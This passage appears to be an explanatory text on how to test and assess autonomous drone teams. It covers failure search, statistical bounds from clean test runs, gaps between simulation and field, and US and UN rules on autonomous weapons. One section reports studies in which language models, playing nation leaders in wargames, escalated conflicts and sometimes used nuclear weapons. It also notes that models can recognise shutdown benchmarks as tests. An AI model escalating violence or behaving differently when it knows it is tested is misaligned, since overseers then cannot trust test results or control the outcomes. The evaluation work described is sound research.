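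Suppose the team fails only if the operator stops one of its eight drones during one of 180 ten-second windows and under one of ten kinds of attack. That is one case in 8 × 180 × 10 = 14,400, so random testing would need 14,400 runs on average to hit it. If the distance shrinks whenever one of these conditions gets closer to the value that causes the failure, the program can try the eight drones, then the ten attacks, and then halve the time range eight times, for 26 runs in all. In real simulators, the distance rarely shrinks this steadily. If drone 4 stays in its sector until all three conditions are exactly right, the distance doesn't change as they get closer, and the search does no better than random testing.

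A more elaborate method is *adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed for software that prevents collisions between aircraft (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2015). The tester is a learning program that chooses the disturbances at each step and is rewarded for causing a failure with disturbances that are as likely as possible. It therefore looks for the failure most likely to occur in practice, rather than one that needs twenty rare events in a row.

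Directed search finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are. Suppose engineers place half of their disturbances at handovers, where 20 per cent of the runs fail, and half at other moments, where 0.1 per cent do. The raw average is about 10 per cent, but this number has no useful meaning. If random disturbances coincide with a handover once in 180 searches, the failure rate is

(1/180) × 20% + (179/180) × 0.1% ≈ 0.21%.

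The figure is 20 per cent if an adversary can time the disturbance. The same test results support both figures, and the assessor has to decide which one applies.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the team completes 300 simulated searches without a failure. If the true failure rate per search is *p*, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent. An assessor can therefore rule out rates above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. For *n* clean runs, the upper bound is

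1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A team of drones that fails on 1 per cent of its missions has a 63 per cent probability (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 100 missions. To show with the same confidence that this probability is no more than 5 per cent, the engineers would need about 5,840 clean runs. One failure among the 300 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate per mission to about 1.6 per cent.

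The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the engineers used ten maps with 30 runs each, and whether a run fails depends entirely on the map, they have tested only ten cases, and the upper bound is 26 per cent. The bound also applies to only one version of the software. If the engineers correct a fault after run 180 fails, and the remaining 120 runs are clean, only those 120 runs count for the new version, and its bound is 2.5 per cent. For drones that keep learning in the field, every update creates a new version.

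Most importantly, the missions have to resemble the tests. An adversary, unlike the weather, may study the test report and deliberately create conditions that make the team fail. Suppose one setting in 10,000 always causes failure. Three hundred random tests will miss it 97 per cent of the time. If an adversary finds that setting and uses it on every mission, the team will fail every time, even though the failure rate was calculated correctly from tests without failures.

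The Go program KataGo won 1,000 straight games against the first attacker, which would put the upper bound on its loss rate at 0.3 per cent, but the next attacker won nearly every game. When an attacker can adapt, the assessor should therefore ask how much effort it takes to find a failure. The assessor might report that "two specialists with a copy of the policy and a month of computing time found no way to make the drones enter the village". This is a weaker statement than a percentage, but the tests can support it.

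### From the simulator to the field

Even a long record of simulated runs without failures describes only the simulated drones. In real use, camera images have glare and blur, radios lose messages in bursts, and operators look away.

Suppose the drones fly at 15 m/s and brake at 5 m/s², so each needs 22.5 metres to stop. The simulator assumes that braking begins half a second after the first sign of trouble, which brings the total distance to 30 metres. The engineers add a margin and close a 50-metre strip around the village, and every simulated stop succeeds. In the field, the camera picture arrives late and the operator is watching another drone, so the delay is three seconds. The drone now travels 67.5 metres and stops over the gardens. The simulator modelled the drone correctly but underestimated how long the operator would take to respond.

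DARPA's air-combat programme shows how much work it can take to move a learned policy from a simulator to a real aircraft. In August 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in a simulator. It had exact information about its opponent's position, which no fighter's sensors provide, and it relied on head-on gun attacks that pilots' training rules forbid. When DARPA flew learned policies on a modified F-16 called the X-62A in December 2022, it reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation. By September 2023, when the X-62A flew its first dogfights against a crewed F-16, the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights.

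This measures the work needed to get from simulator to field, not the loss in performance. DARPA announced no score for the real dogfights, so outsiders can't compare their outcome with the five-to-nil result. The safety pilots on board never had to switch the program off during these dogfights, which is a good sign for the program but doesn't show how well a pilot could take over at the worst moment.

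Adams, Hamell and Walker, in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the workload of one person who commanded more than 100 ground and air robots in field exercises for OFFSET, DARPA's swarm programme. The commander completed the missions, but the workload rose above the threshold for overload for a few minutes at a time. These periods matter because a search drone flies 900 metres in one minute. Engineers should therefore simulate an operator who is sometimes overloaded, and base the length and timing of the overload on trials with people.

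Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by repeating a sample of the simulated runs, including the stops, with real drones and comparing the results. If the simulator predicts that a drone needs 30 metres to stop and the field trials average 45, engineers can correct the simulator and rerun the tests. But they can do this only for conditions they can safely create in the field. They won't fly a drone with a falsified position towards an inhabited village, so the simulator remains unchecked for some of the most important cases.

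### Language models in wargames

A language model may one day give a team its orders, and researchers have tested how such models behave as leaders in a crisis. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). In each game, eight copies of the same model governed eight fictional nations for 14 turns. The copies chose actions from a list that ranged from negotiations to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Each game began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

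All five models in the study escalated conflicts to some degree, often suddenly, and tended to start arms races. A few games ended in nuclear strikes. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be helpful and safe. All five models are now obsolete. The study ran each model only ten times per scenario, so where a model used no nuclear weapons, the upper bound on the rate is again 26 per cent.

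Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used more recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. Each side could announce one move and make another, so the models could bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence.

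Play in a game may not predict real conduct, so these rates may be less alarming than they seem. The models were trained on many thrillers and strategy books in which crises escalate, and they may continue the story that the prompt suggests. Nothing is at stake in the game, and giving players a ladder of nuclear options encourages them to use it. People also behave more recklessly in games than they would in office. Biyani and colleagues found that other models could usually recognise their shutdown benchmarks as tests, and a nuclear crisis between invented countries must be easier to recognise as a test than a half-finished programming task.

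Payne's own results strengthen this objection. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. An assessor who had run only the open-ended version would have called it cautious. The escalation rate depends on both the model and the rules of the game, so a rate measured in one situation can't be carried over to a different one.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and simulated teams of language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the US and China. The overall patterns were similar, but the models differed from the experts in many particular choices. The similarity is limited evidence that simulations reflect how people make decisions in a crisis, because the experts were also playing a game.

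The objection that violent play doesn't prove a model would be violent in office applies equally to peaceful play. Wargames are most useful for comparisons, such as testing whether a deadline or a different instruction changes the same model's choices. A more informative test for the search drones would be to let the model command a simulated team with its real functions and count the unauthorised calls.

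### What the United States requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that this version added an approval flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development. The directive applies to weapons, so it would cover armed drones but not the unarmed search drones, even if both used the same software.

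The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires realistic tests to show that a system works as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. The system must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or ask the operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Engineers must test the system again after changes.

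These are sensible demands, and some of them go further than tests can. The assessor can compare them with the evidence as follows:

| What the directive requires | What tests can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **Works against adaptive adversaries** | No failure found with a stated effort | What a better attacker would find |
| **Stays within the intended time and area** | An upper bound on violations in the tested conditions | Untested conditions, and errors in the drones' own position readings |
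| **Operators can switch it off** | How often and how fast stops succeed | Stops during overload, jamming or a new kind of fault |
| **New tests after changes** | Whether the new version passes the old tests | Failures that the change has introduced elsewhere |

The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of test runs. Officials can therefore demand more evidence for a more dangerous weapon, but 300 clean runs and 6,000 can both support the claim that a system has passed realistic tests. The directive was also written for weapon systems in general, so a stop that works on each of eight drones would satisfy its literal wording even if a ninth drone flew in to finish a stopped drone's task.

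The directive may change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days and, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or restricted operators' judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported his concern about the short timetable. The deadline was 3 September, so an assessor should check which version is in force before relying on any clause.

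Another change, this one in US targeting doctrine, affects what the tests need to measure. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, covers the doctrine's April 2026 revision. The revision describes future systems in which AI would start an action while a human monitors it, whereas a human starts it now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

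The difference between approving and monitoring a weapon's fire matters most when the operator is slow. Suppose an operator needs eight seconds to judge a target and the weapon is ready to fire after five. If the weapon needs approval, it waits three more seconds for the operator's decision, but if the operator only monitors it, it fires before the operator has judged the target. A test of the monitored version must therefore include the operator's reaction time, which is optional in a test of the version that needs approval.

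### What states agreed in Geneva

The 128 states party to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons on the night of 4 September 2026. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the US and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding rules, and that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots considered the text "substantially diluted in the last hours". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

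The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text at a later meeting, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides a machine transcript. The text affirms that the laws of war apply and requires "control and human judgment". It also lists measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

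That requirement is harder to meet for a team of drones with learned policies than for a single programmed weapon. Nobody can work out the drones' policies by reading their weights, so people learn about the effects mainly from tests, which cover a tiny share of the possible circumstances. An assessor can say how the team behaved in 1,024 combinations of conditions and how closely field trials matched those results in a few of them. Whether this counts as understanding is a legal question as well as an engineering one.

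According to a United Nations transcript from the last day of the talks, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. An armed robot team that could attack without approval might therefore be covered even if its operators normally require approval. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets chosen by people and a category from which the system chooses its own targets. "Attack the three vehicles at this crossroads" would specify a group, while "attack any vehicle of this type" would leave the choice to the system. To find out which of these the software actually does, testers would have to check whether it also attacks a fourth vehicle that arrives.

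The drafts were more specific about deactivation than the chair's summary. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep two points from the chair's draft: that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, and that people can deactivate or neutralise it. Neither point appears in the summary. Austria complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had disappeared at the last minute, so an assessor should check that the final report contains a deactivation clause before citing one.

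Even a clear duty to make weapons deactivatable would leave open how reliably deactivation must work. One successful demonstration proves that people can deactivate a team, but an operator also needs to know how often they will succeed. In a team of fifty, a stop command that reaches each agent 99 per cent of the time will often miss at least one.

States also disagree about what the text obliges them to do. Türkiye declared that the word "must" only reflects obligations each state already has, and that human control need not be constant or direct. It reads the text as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a roughly similar case, in which a Swedish drone picked and bombed its own target while relying on a human-drawn map. Türkiye also rejected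 any duty to share source code or training data. Without these, outsiders could hardly repeat a state's tests or train an attacker against its weapons. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

Campaigners wanted binding rules from the start. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (March 2026) urged states to turn the draft into a legally binding instrument and to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of one section. The phrase implies that the section's requirements are not legal obligations.

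In November, the convention's review conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). To apply such a ban, states would have to agree on how much testing, and against what kind of attacker, is needed to show that a team of weapons is predictable enough.
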